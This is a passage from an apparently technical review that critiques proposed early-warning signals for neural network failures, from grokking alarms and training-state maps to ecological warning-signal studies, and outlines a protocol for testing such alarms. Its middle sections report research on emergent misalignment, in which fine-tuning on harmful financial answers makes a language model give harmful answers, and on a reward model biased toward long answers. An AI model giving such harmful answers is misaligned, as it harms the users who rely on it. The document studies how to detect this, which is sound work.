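Xu tested the alarm on two tasks across a wide range of learning rates. In SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million parameters translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a transformer with about 150,000 parameters learns from just 50 strings of parentheses to give the nesting depth at every position. A run counts as grokked when test accuracy is at least 98% in three successive evaluations. Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in 11 of them. The other one grokked at step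 2,500 with no alarm. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked, and the alarm came first in all 15.

### What the alarm says about timing

In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm sounded at step 3,000 and the network generalized at step 115,000. Xu describes this as a warning window of 97%, and windows of 90% or more are common in the results. But a window of 90% means that the alarm sounded in the first tenth of the run, when the end could be almost any distance away. These six runs all had their alarm at step 1,000:

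| Task | Learning rate | Alarm | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 7,200 |
| SCAN | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 14,500 |
| Dyck | 3 × 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Dyck | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 10,800 |
| Dyck | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 44,000 |

Engineers already know the learning rate, and lower rates mean longer runs. Once the rate is fixed, the timing of the alarm adds little to a prediction of when a run will generalize. Two SCAN runs at 5 × 10⁻⁴ both had alarms at step 1,500, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Of the three Dyck runs at 10⁻⁴, the one with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) generalized last, and the one with the latest alarm (step 13,500) generalized first, at step 29,000.

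Xu proposes a law to turn the alarm into a forecast. For SCAN, with t the step at which the network generalizes,

$$\text{lead} = 0.149\,t^{1.18}$$

The law fits the 11 runs with an R² of 0.990, but it can't hold for long runs. The lead equals the whole run when 0.149 t^0.18 = 1, at t ≈ 39,200 steps, and beyond that the alarm would have to sound before training starts. For the run of 115,000 steps, the law gives a lead of about 140,000 steps. The corresponding law for Dyck fails in the same way at about 51,000 steps. To forecast with the SCAN law, one solves it for t given the step of the alarm, but an alarm at step 1,000 gives two solutions, about 2,600 and about 33,000 steps.

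The fit is excellent because the lead is t minus the alarm step. When the alarm step is small, the lead is nearly t, so plotting the lead against t almost plots t against itself. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 in each of the same 11 runs would give an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. Xu takes an exponent above 1 to mean that the warning improves in slower runs, but the fixed alarm also gives an exponent above 1 and uses no information about the network. It would also have come before generalization in all 27 SCAN and Dyck runs that grokked, including the one that the defect missed.

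The leads also depend on how Xu dates the gain. In one Dyck run, the alarm sounded at step 200. Test accuracy first reached 95% at step 600 and met the 98% criterion at step 2,900, so the lead is either 400 or 2,700 steps. For the three SCAN runs at 10⁻⁴, changing the criterion to 95% cuts the leads from 5,300–6,200 steps to 1,500–2,300. In a Dyck run at the highest learning rate, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but then swung up and down until step 11,900. Xu counts this run as having a lead of 11,000 steps.

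In all six runs for which Xu reports when accuracy reached 95%, the alarm still came first. The defect appears to rise early in training, before these networks generalize well, but we lack evidence that the timing of this rise is informative.

### Interventions and the weight trajectory

Xu also tried to change the defect directly. Two interventions increase it, using either one large push to the weights or repeated small additions of noise. Two others suppress it by removing or penalizing the part of each gradient outside a low-dimensional subspace, which Xu takes from the path of the weights in an ordinary training run.

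| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grokked | 9,500–17,500 steps | 2,900 steps |
| One large push | No effect | Did not grok | 1,500 steps |
| Repeated noise | No effect | 8,500 steps | About 40% faster |
| Remove outside part | Did not grok | 28,500 steps | 4,500 steps |
| Penalize outside part | Did not grok | Did not grok | Slower |

Suppression delayed or prevented grokking on every task, and Xu concludes that the curvature behind the defect is necessary. But the suppression confined training to a few directions out of hundreds of thousands, which would probably slow most kinds of learning. A fairer control would confine training to the same number of directions, chosen in some other way.

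The evidence from increasing the defect is mixed. With noise, SCAN took 8,500 steps, compared with 9,500 for the fastest ordinary run. That is 11% faster, although Xu reports 32%. A 32% gain would fit a baseline of 12,500 steps, which is within the range of the ordinary runs. Those runs differ by as much as 8,000 steps, so the effect could easily be chance. On modular arithmetic, increasing the defect had no effect on when test accuracy rose.

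Another of Xu's candidates was the path of the weights. Xu saved the attention weights at regular intervals, subtracted their starting values, and applied principal component analysis to the changes. The first component accounts for all the variation if the weights have moved in a straight line, and for less if they have turned. In a Dyck run, this share peaked at step 600 and then fell, 2,300 steps before the network met the 98% criterion. On SCAN, the share kept rising during and after the gain, without the expected fall beforehand.

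Xu suggests that the SCAN model's separate encoder, which reads the command, settles first and hides a later turn in the decoder, which writes the actions. Nobody has tested this, though it would be easy to compute the share separately for the two parts. The Dyck result is also less impressive than it looks. The run it comes from first reached 95% accuracy at step 600, so by that criterion the peak coincided with the gain.

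Another measure was how far two of the attention matrices are from commuting (how much their product depends on the order of multiplication). Xu reports that it peaked no later than the gain in accuracy in all six runs. The peaks fell at step 600 in all three Dyck runs and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs, although the networks reached 95% accuracy at quite different times. Choosing step 600 for every run, without measuring anything, would also have given a time no later than the gain in all six.

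### Runs that never generalize

Runs that grok can show a missed alarm, but only runs that don't can show a false one. There are few of them, and most come without the measurement that matters:

| Quantity | Runs that never generalized | Behaviour in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| LLC, squaring networks | None shown | |
| LLC, Lakkapragada's networks | 332 | Not measured |
| Local dimension | 10 | Rose, then stayed mostly flat |
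| Defect, SCAN and Dyck, main runs | 2 | Missing from the results |
| Defect, SCAN and Dyck, no weight decay | 6 | Alarms not reported |
| Defect, modular arithmetic | 6 | Grew 30 to 50 times |

Xu claims "no false positives" based on the six runs without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights, which Xu relies on to make these networks grok). But the claim means only that none of the six grokked. A false positive would be an alarm in one of those runs, and Xu doesn't report whether there were any.

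The last row has the most direct evidence. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained transformers on six operations modulo 97. The models grokked four of them, and the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. On the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, test accuracy never exceeded 78%, yet the defect still grew 30- to 50-fold, well beyond the tenfold rise that the alarm requires. The alarm also requires a defect above 20, which may have kept it from going off in some of those runs, since a thirtyfold rise passes 20 only from a baseline above about 0.67.

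Xu concludes that a rise in the defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The SCAN run that grokked without an alarm casts doubt on the claim that it is necessary, at least for the alarm as defined. An engineer who stopped every run that had no alarm would have stopped this one before it grokked. Continuing to train after every tenfold rise could also have meant running the two failing operations to the limit of 200,000 steps without either one grokking.

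## Whether any of these quantities shows that a model is close to failing

The quantities researchers have tried so far describe failures better than they predict them. A damage variable for metal can predict rupture because it has a law of growth and a critical value. A neural network would need a separate law and critical value for each situation in which it can fail. A training run can go wrong, fine-tuning can change how a finished model behaves, and a deployed model can handle some inputs badly even though its weights no longer change.

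### Training runs that go wrong

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between a few unobserved states. Each state produces measurements in its own typical range, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. An algorithm can infer the likely states from the measurements alone.

Hu, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to training in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023). They reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics, such as the overall size of the weights and how much they vary, and fitted one hidden Markov model to many runs that differed only in random seed. The fitted model gives a map of training in which each run follows a path from state to state.

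The map had several paths for a small transformer learning to add modulo 113. All 40 runs started in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3. Some went there directly, and others passed through one or two extra states and took longer. On the direct path, the size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations after the network had memorised its training data. On the slower paths, it first fell by 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations. All 40 runs of an image classifier followed a single path, but runs took more than one path when Hu and colleagues removed the parts of its architecture that stabilise training.

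"Latent State Models of Training Dynamics" calls a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend a larger share of their checkpoints in it converge later. This definition can be applied only after the runs finish. Suppose that, of two runs with 100 checkpoints each, one converges at checkpoint 30, and the other spends checkpoints 31 to 70 in an extra state and converges at checkpoint 70. The extra state takes up 40% of the slow run, but that figure isn't known until the delay is over. The share also rises with the delay almost automatically, because the time spent in the extra state is the delay.

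Entering the extra state at checkpoint 31 might still have been a useful warning. Hu and colleagues did not test this, because they say they are not forecasting convergence from earlier steps. Their procedure would also have to change before it could be used during a run, because it rescales each statistic by its average and spread over up to 1,000 checkpoints, including later ones.

A hidden Markov model is also badly suited to predicting how much time is left before a failure. If the chance of leaving a state is 2% per checkpoint, the expected wait is 50 checkpoints when the run enters the state, and it is still 50 after the run has been there for 100. In metal, by contrast, the time left shrinks as damage grows. The training maps therefore provide neither a law of growth nor a critical value, and they were built to explain slow learning rather than failure.

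Testing whether a quantity gives real warning of failure requires many runs of the same model, some of which go wrong. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia language models, which gives ten seeds at each of five sizes. It finds that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. Engineers would have to identify those exceptions from the quantity while they could still intervene, which is much harder than separating them from the other runs once all have finished.

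### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small and specialised dataset. It can change much more than the intended skill. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then reported a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned states. If a matching change in the weights came before the harmful answers, it could serve as a warning.

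Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for such a change in Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer, and trained the model on the harmful answers, then the safe ones, then the harmful ones again. They also ran the experiment with the harmful and safe phases swapped. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices. In the smallest version, the added matrices are just two lists of numbers.

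To detect a turn in the path of these numbers, they compared the position v at step t with the positions five steps earlier and later:

$$C_t = \cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right)$$

C is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns by a right angle, and +1 if it doubles back. But C can also rise while the underlying direction stays the same, if the steady movement shrinks relative to the random movement. If the steady movement over five steps has length d and the random movement has typical length s, then C is about −d²/(d² + s²). When d falls from much larger than s to a third of s, C rises from near −1 to −0.1. Rao and colleagues ignored very small movements, which removes only the worst cases.

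In the first phase of harmful training, C spiked near step 200 without a matching change in the share of misaligned answers. In later phases, C rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This is evidence against using C as a warning, but it would be more convincing if both measurements came from the same run. The spike comes from a run with a single small adapter, while the behaviour scores cited beside it come from a run with larger adapters throughout the model.

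The behaviour itself also depended on the data. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and after Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, harmful training could misalign the realigned model again. A warning signal calibrated on the original data might therefore have tracked answer length.

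Even the apparent sharpness may come partly from the scoring. Another language model gave each answer an alignment score from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 and was reasonably coherent. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and their average falls steadily:

| Average alignment score | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% |
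| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

The share stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though the average score falls at a constant rate. Plotting the average would show whether this had happened.

These experiments do not establish a critical value or a law for how misalignment grows. They also do not show whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) would do better, because Rao and colleagues tracked gradients and the movement of the added weights but did not estimate the LLC.

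### Phantom transitions

A falling loss can hide a different failure, in which the model keeps ranking the wrong word above the right one. Suppose the right word's probability rises from 1% to 30% while a near-synonym's rises from 5% to 45%. The loss falls from 4.6 to 1.2, but the model still ranks the near-synonym first.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied this with ten sentences and five small language models. One sentence describes a general who would spend his life consumed by "shame", with "guilt" as the rival. They propose an order parameter Φ that combines the model's probabilities with the similarity between words. Let p be a word's probability and G the cosine of the angle between two words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. With g for the right word and c for its rival,

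$$\Phi = \sum_i p_i\left(G_{ig}^2-G_{ic}^2\right) = (p_g-p_c)(1-G_{gc}^2) + \text{drag}$$

The drag is the contribution of all other words. For "longing" and "yearning", G is about 0.85, so a probability lead of 0.4 adds only 0.11 to Φ. If G were 0.3, the same lead would add 0.36.

Φ sometimes jumped in a single training step. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni asked whether the jumps were phase transitions in the embeddings, and tested this by freezing the embeddings and fine-tuning with LoRA:

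| Model | Sharp jumps, all weights trained | Sharp jumps, embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-2-medium | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Sharp jumps also occurred in Pythia-70M with its embeddings frozen, so a jump doesn't require the embeddings to change. The fact that some jumps disappeared with LoRA doesn't show otherwise, because LoRA is also slower. In SmolLM-360M, it widens the gap between the two words' scores about 35 times more slowly at the same learning rate.

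They conclude that the jumps come from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. This function can make steady change look abrupt. As a word's score rises in steps of 2, from 4 below all its rivals combined to 4 above, its probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and then 98%. This is a good reason not to infer an internal reorganisation from a probability curve.

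But the softmax can't explain the main example as described. At one step for "longing", the gap between the two words' scores reportedly rose by only 0.009 while the right word's probability went from 0.5 to 0.95. For the probability to rise that much, the word's score must rise by 2.9 relative to all other words combined. The reported gap compares only two words and rescales their embeddings to length one, so the model's actual scores must have moved by far more than 0.009. Freezing the embeddings doesn't rule out an internal cause either, because LoRA still changes the attention layers.

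Some reported values of Φ also conflict with its definition. With 95% of the probability on "longing", Φ can't exceed about 0.3, but the reported value is 0.95. The figures for Pythia-70M do fit the definition, but they show that Φ can be negative even when the right word is far more probable than its rival. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni list "terror", with "fear" as its rival, as a failure because Φ ended at −0.116. The drag was −0.177, so the right word's lead contributed +0.061. With G = 0.466, that is a lead of about 0.078, which equals the entire probability of "terror". Φ was negative only because of other words. Comparing the two probabilities directly would have been simpler and more accurate.

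The paper does propose a critical value. A word overtakes its rival within the training budget if G times the learning rate exceeds a threshold, which Prakash and Dontabhaktuni measure separately for each model. They then predicted the threshold for a model they had not used before, GPT-Neo-125M, with an error of only 2.1%. Their formula for LoRA is

$$\theta^* = \frac{G\,\eta}{H} = \frac{0.971\times 10^{-4}}{1.70} = 5.71\times10^{-5}$$

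Here η is the learning rate that the user intends to use, and H is an average over three earlier models, whose own values were 0.90, 1.37 and 2.83. The formula makes the threshold proportional to η, although the threshold is supposed to be a property of the model. With the rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ that they call standard elsewhere, the prediction doubles and is wrong by almost a factor of two. Averaging the three earlier models' thresholds gives 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, within 10% of the measured value. One successful prediction from such a formula is weak evidence. The threshold also concerns the choice of learning rate, so it wouldn't show how close a model in training is to failing.

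### A deployed model with fixed weights

The LLC depends only on the parameters and the data distribution, so it can't change if a company deploys a model with fixed weights and keeps measuring it on the same distribution. Any movement in the estimate comes from the sampler. Curvature and the size of the weights can't change either. Yet the model can begin to fail because users ask about new subjects, conversations grow longer or an attacker finds a new prompt.

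Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is x₁, and every training example has x₂ = 0. The training loss depends only on w₁, so λ = 1/2 for any value of w₂. Two models with w₁ = 1 therefore have the same λ and the same loss on the training distribution, but on new inputs with x₂ = 1, a model with w₂ = 0 is right and a model with w₂ = 100 is wrong by 100.

Measuring λ on a different distribution reveals part of the problem. The targets can be the model's own predictions, since the right answers may be unknown. If x₁ and x₂ both vary in the new inputs, changing either weight changes the predictions, so λ = 1. The rise from 1/2 to 1 shows that predictions on the new inputs depend on a parameter that the training data never constrained. That could be a useful sign of unfamiliar inputs. But λ rises by the same amount in both models, so it doesn't show which one is wrong. Finding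 that out requires the right answers, which are enough to compute the error directly.

Researchers can also study a changing data source by training new models on successive slices of it. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this approach, with a hidden Markov model fitted to the models' weights. The models generalised better to periods in the same hidden state as their training data than to periods across a boundary between states. This suggests that weights can reflect shifts in the data that matter for performance. But a model whose weights never change can't reflect a later shift, so someone would first have to collect the new data and train another model on them.

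### Biases in a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) comes nearest to using a distribution-dependent measurement on a practical failure. The paper studies a reward model, a network that scores answers to guide the training of a chatbot. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. This one had 9 billion parameters and, like many reward models, was biased towards long and richly formatted answers.

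The RM-Bench benchmark exposes this bias by varying the style of right and wrong answers. The right answer has the richer style in the Easy part, the styles match in the Normal part, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the Hard part. Wang and colleagues estimated the susceptibility of the loss on each part to each of 74,508 training pairs. This susceptibility is how the average loss over nearby parameter settings would respond to giving that pair more weight. They then inverted the relation, as in the earlier patterning experiments, to find weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, and trained the model again with those weights.

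| Part of RM-Bench | Accuracy before | Change in loss the formula aimed for | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | +2.0 | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | −1.0 | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | −2.0 | 56.6% |

The gain on the Hard part averaged 14.2 points over five seeds, with almost no change in overall accuracy. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify training data that contribute to a known bias in a fairly large model. The weights also helped when Wang and colleagues used them to train 2- and 27-billion-parameter models from the same family, but the gain was only 2.8 points on a model with a different architecture.

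The measurements were not an early warning of the bias, however, because the benchmark had already exposed the problem. The model's accuracy on the Hard part was below the 50% expected from guessing before anyone computed a susceptibility. The calculation took about 2,000 GPU hours.

Such a measurement can miss side effects of retraining. One section of the benchmark tests whether the model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. On the Easy part of that section, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% after retraining. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The formula had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop in accuracy from 44.1 percentage points to 13.3.

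The three measurements averaged over all subjects, so they couldn't represent this failure separately. With fifteen measurements, one for each combination of subject and difficulty, the same accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but a different benchmark fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 before. When the method measures benchmark losses, it can reveal effects only on behaviour that a benchmark covers.

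The formula also indicates which way to change the data, but not reliably by how much. Wang and colleagues point out that the reweighting was far too strong for a formula that assumes small changes. Accuracy moved the intended way on the Easy and Hard parts but fell slightly on the Normal part, where the formula aimed for a lower loss. The study therefore does not give a law for predicting how much a bias worsens as the data change, or a threshold beyond which the model counts as having failed.

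### Coupling between benchmark scores

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, proposes both a growth law and a critical value, but they describe how models of different sizes compare. The study uses the published benchmark scores of 63 language models from 16 families. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. For two neighbouring sizes in a family, the coupling is the change in the TruthfulQA score divided by the change in the HellaSwag score:

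$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta\,\text{TruthfulQA}}{\Delta\,\text{HellaSwag}} \approx \gamma_0\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_c}$$

N is the number of parameters, and γ₀ and N_c depend on the family and its training. Below the critical size N_c, the larger of two neighbouring models does better on HellaSwag but worse on TruthfulQA. Above N_c, the larger model does better on both. Amin reports that this change is not visible in the loss.

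The estimates of N_c range from 0.12 billion parameters for one family to 7 billion for another. The highest estimate comes from a family of only three models, which gives only two values of γ. For Pythia, the best-studied family, the estimate is 3.5 billion, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so the change may not happen within the family at all. The two scores also have a correlation of −0.989 across all eight Pythia models. Two of those models are larger than 3.5 billion parameters, so any reversal above that size can only be slight.

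The main confirmation of Amin's predicted boundary is weaker than he claims. From the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the HellaSwag score rises by 13.9 points and the TruthfulQA score stays at 31.1%, so γ is 0. Amin used OLMo's scores to set the boundary that he says this result independently confirms. The estimate of γ is also imprecise. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. If the two models' errors were independent, γ would have an error of about 0.16, larger than the ±0.1 band that Amin uses to define the transition.

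Another argument is that the two scores no longer conflict once each is divided by the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token. Suppose HellaSwag rises from 30 to 65 and TruthfulQA falls from 25 to 20 as the width grows tenfold. After division, HellaSwag goes from 30 to 6.5 and TruthfulQA from 25 to 2. Both now fall, so the correlation is positive, but only because of the division. Amin acknowledges that this can happen and relies on separate measurements inside the models for support.

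The proposed correction is to add a "truth direction" inside a small Pythia model. According to the abstract, this corrects 60% of misaligned outputs, but the results section counts outputs that changed. In one example, the question is what follows if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The changed output describes Antarctica as a paradise for penguins, which is more relevant than the original but doesn't answer the question.

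The approach does predict benchmark scores. An equation fitted to the Pythia models predicted the scores of three Llama-2 models with an average error of 5.6%, compared with 10.2% for the best simple curve. That may help someone choose which size of model to train. It gives no information about when a given model will fail, because a model's size doesn't change during training or use. A positive γ means only that the larger of two models scored higher on both tests, not that a model is truthful.

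### The case for measuring hidden structure

The failures in these studies were already visible in the models' outputs, and structural measurements are least needed in such cases. Defenders of these measurements care most about changes that no output test has yet revealed. Wang and colleagues argue that a network can often reach low loss or high reward in several ways, so it may generalise in a way nobody intended. They expect the way a model computes its answers to affect the shape of the loss landscape around it, even when its training loss is low.

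Small networks can perform equally well using different strategies, and the LLC can sometimes distinguish them. The bracket networks described earlier could fit their training data with either of two rules, and in the reinforcement-learning study the estimated LLC differed between strategies even on states where their regret was equal. If a large model made a similar switch to an undesirable strategy, its ordinary test scores might not change until it met inputs that exposed the problem. A measurement that revealed the switch would be very useful, even if it took a lot of computation and often raised false alarms. Researchers may not need to specify the failure in advance, since the susceptibilities of individual attention heads picked out the induction circuit without anyone specifying it.

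Still, a structural change can be harmless or even desirable, and the LLC doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A change in the LLC is therefore at most a reason to inspect the model. Calibration is also harder when failures are hidden, because setting a critical value requires known examples of models that later failed. Deliberately misaligned models could provide more examples. Researchers could take the fine-tuning runs of Rao and colleagues, with answer lengths matched, and estimate the LLC on a fixed set of harmless questions at every checkpoint before the first harmful answers appear.

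## How to test a claimed warning signal

To find out whether a quantity warns of failure, researchers would have to train many copies of a model and let some fail. They would set a rule for raising an alarm in advance, then count how often it raises one before a failure and how often it raises one without a failure following. No experiment described so far has done all of this. Ecologists have tried similar tests on lakes and animal populations, and many of the problems they met would also arise with neural networks.

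### A study that could settle the question

Suppose the claim is that the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) gives warning before fine-tuning makes a small language model misaligned. A study could test this in six steps:

1. Define failure by the model's outputs before measuring anything else. A run might fail at the first checkpoint where at least 5% of its answers to 1,000 fixed questions are harmful, if the next checkpoint confirms it. Also decide when a warning counts, for example between 100 and 1,000 steps before the failure.
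2. Choose the sampler settings and the alarm threshold on a first group of runs, then leave them alone.
3. Train many more runs with different seeds, including runs in which nothing fails. Some of these healthy runs should use a weak dose of the harmful data. Otherwise, the alarm might only detect which data a run is using.
4. Cut off the healthy runs at the same range of steps as the failing ones, so that a quantity that rises in every run can't pass for a warning.
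5. Build rival alarms from the loss, the size of the gradient and ordinary evaluations. Set their thresholds on the first group too, aiming for the same rate of false alarms.
6. Score every alarm on the new runs only, and report the missed failures, the false alarms and the lead times.

Testers have to choose the alarm threshold before they see the results, because it largely determines them. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports warnings up to 16 days ahead with a threshold of one standard deviation, but more than half of the cases without a collapse also set off the alarm. At two standard deviations, the false-positive rate fell to about 10%, but the alarm caught at most 65% of collapses. Someone who chose the threshold afterwards could report the 16-day warning from one setting and the 10% false-positive rate from the other.

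Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues followed several of these steps in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (2025). They trained neural networks to recognise approaching transitions in simulated systems, including dryland vegetation. Half the simulations never came near a transition, and the team cut these to match the others. All eight samples from each simulation went into the same group (training or test), so no classifier could score well by recognising a simulation it had already seen. The classifiers did well on new runs of the systems they had trained on, but some did no better than chance on other systems. A threshold set on small language models might likewise fail on large ones.

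The hardest baseline to beat may be the failure score itself. If a run counts as failed when 5% of its answers are harmful, an alarm can be set at 1% without any new quantity. The baselines should also get as much compute as the proposed signal. In the stage experiments, tracking the LLC took far more compute than training did, and the difference would be enough to run a great many test questions. The comparison should also include an alarm set at a fixed training step, since it would have preceded grokking at least as reliably as Xu's commutator defect did.

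Small studies can't establish low error rates. If an alarm stays silent in six healthy runs out of six, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 healthy runs with no alarm. At the same confidence level, an alarm that catches 18 failures out of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

### Judging signals only by systems that collapsed

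Ecologists often tested warning signals on historical collapses because those were the records they had. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that this makes a signal look better than it is. They simulated an animal population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but in 266 runs a chance string of deaths pushed the population below the threshold.

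They then checked the period before each collapse for the two usual signs of critical slowing down, rising variance and rising autocorrelation. Both signs were more common in these runs than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance must first move a long way in one direction, and that movement raises both statistics. But most populations that move this way recover, so a forecaster who predicted a collapse from the movement would usually have been wrong.

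The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance of the evidence given innocence with the chance of innocence given the evidence. The equivalent mistake here is to confuse how often a collapse follows a signal with how often a signal precedes a collapse. A study of training runs that all grokked, or all failed, can measure only how often the signal came before that outcome. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with replicates avoid the problem entirely. Engineers can replicate a small network's training run with a new seed, which ecologists can rarely do with a lake.

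Common warning signals can be weak even with suitable comparisons. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system nearing a tipping point to each of three records. They simulated 500 series from each model and tested two alarms, one based on the trend in variance and the other on how well the two models fitted each series. They set both alarms to go off in 5% of the stable series.

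| Record | Data points | Collapses caught by variance | Caught by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Onset of an ice age | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the variance alarm sounded about as often in stable systems as in collapsing ones, so it gave almost no information about which would collapse. Comparing models worked much better, but the test was favourable because the series came from the same equations that the method assumes. Nobody has such equations for a language model that is about to become misaligned.

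### Silent collapses and lasting alarms

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews several collapses that occur without the usual statistical warning signs. In one simulated food chain, a small increase in environmental randomness wipes out the top predator, with no earlier change in the variance of any species. In another model, the variance of the prey falls before the prey die out, so an alarm for rising variance would miss the collapse.

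A signal can also appear in only one part of a system. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, attribute collapses without warning to the directions in which the system is losing stability. In their model of juveniles, adults and predators, the usual signs appeared only in the juveniles, and only when random disturbances affected the juveniles alone. Identical noise in all three groups hid the signs. Training noise in a network is also stronger in some directions than in others, so watching one component could miss a change that is visible in another.

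False alarms are just as systematic. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transitions. More data from such a system would only make the false alarm look more certain. A study therefore needs healthy runs from each kind of training in which people will use the alarm.

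Field data support these worries. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested signals on plankton records from nine lakes. The records included 44 time series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. Most signals did no better than chance, even though the team had prepared the data in the way that gave the most correct predictions for the changing lakes. Few of the changes were the critical transitions that the theory describes.

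### How many alarms are right

Suppose that 2% of checkpoints precede a failure, and that an alarm sounds at 90% of those and at 10% of the rest. Of 1,000 checkpoints, 20 precede a failure and 980 do not, so there are 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are right. The table shows how this depends on the base rate (the share of checkpoints that precede a failure) for alarms that all catch 90% of them:

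| Base rate | Alarm rate at other checkpoints | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

If 90% of alarms are right in a study where half the checkpoints precede a failure, only 16% would be right in ordinary use where 2% of checkpoints do. Researchers can deliberately produce many failures to measure the detection rate, but they then have to recalculate the share of alarms that are right using the base rate users will face.

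An alarm that is right 16% of the time may still be worth having. If each alarm leads to an inspection, finding 18 failures takes 116 inspections, or about 6.4 per failure. The inspections are worthwhile if catching a failure early saves more than 6.4 times the cost of an inspection. Boettiger and colleagues likewise point out that the right balance between missed events and false alarms depends on the consequences of each.

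Counting checkpoints can also mislead, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. The 20 checkpoints before a failure might all come from a single run, in which case 18 alarms among them would count as one success. False alarms have the same problem. If healthy runs have 50 checkpoints each and 10% of those checkpoints raise false alarms, 99.5% of the runs will have at least one false alarm if the alarms are independent, but only 10% will if the alarms cover every checkpoint in the affected runs. Results per run are therefore more useful than results per checkpoint.

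### Curves that drift together

The shared drift described earlier can make two unrelated quantities look linked. For example, one quantity might go 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 over eight checkpoints while another goes 5, 6, 7, 10, 13, 14, 16, 19. Both always rise, so their rank correlation is 1. But the changes in the first are 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and those in the second are 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3, and the correlation between these changes is 0. The second quantity rises by 2 on average whether the first rises by 1 or by 2.

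Differencing, or comparing changes, makes measurement noise more prominent and can hide a real link that acts slowly. A test of a warning signal has to compare a change in the signal with a later change in behaviour, because a correlation between simultaneous changes gives no lead time.

Partial correlation removes the part of a relation that runs through a third quantity, such as the loss. If x and y have correlation r_xy, and their correlations with the third quantity z are r_xz and r_yz, then

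$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

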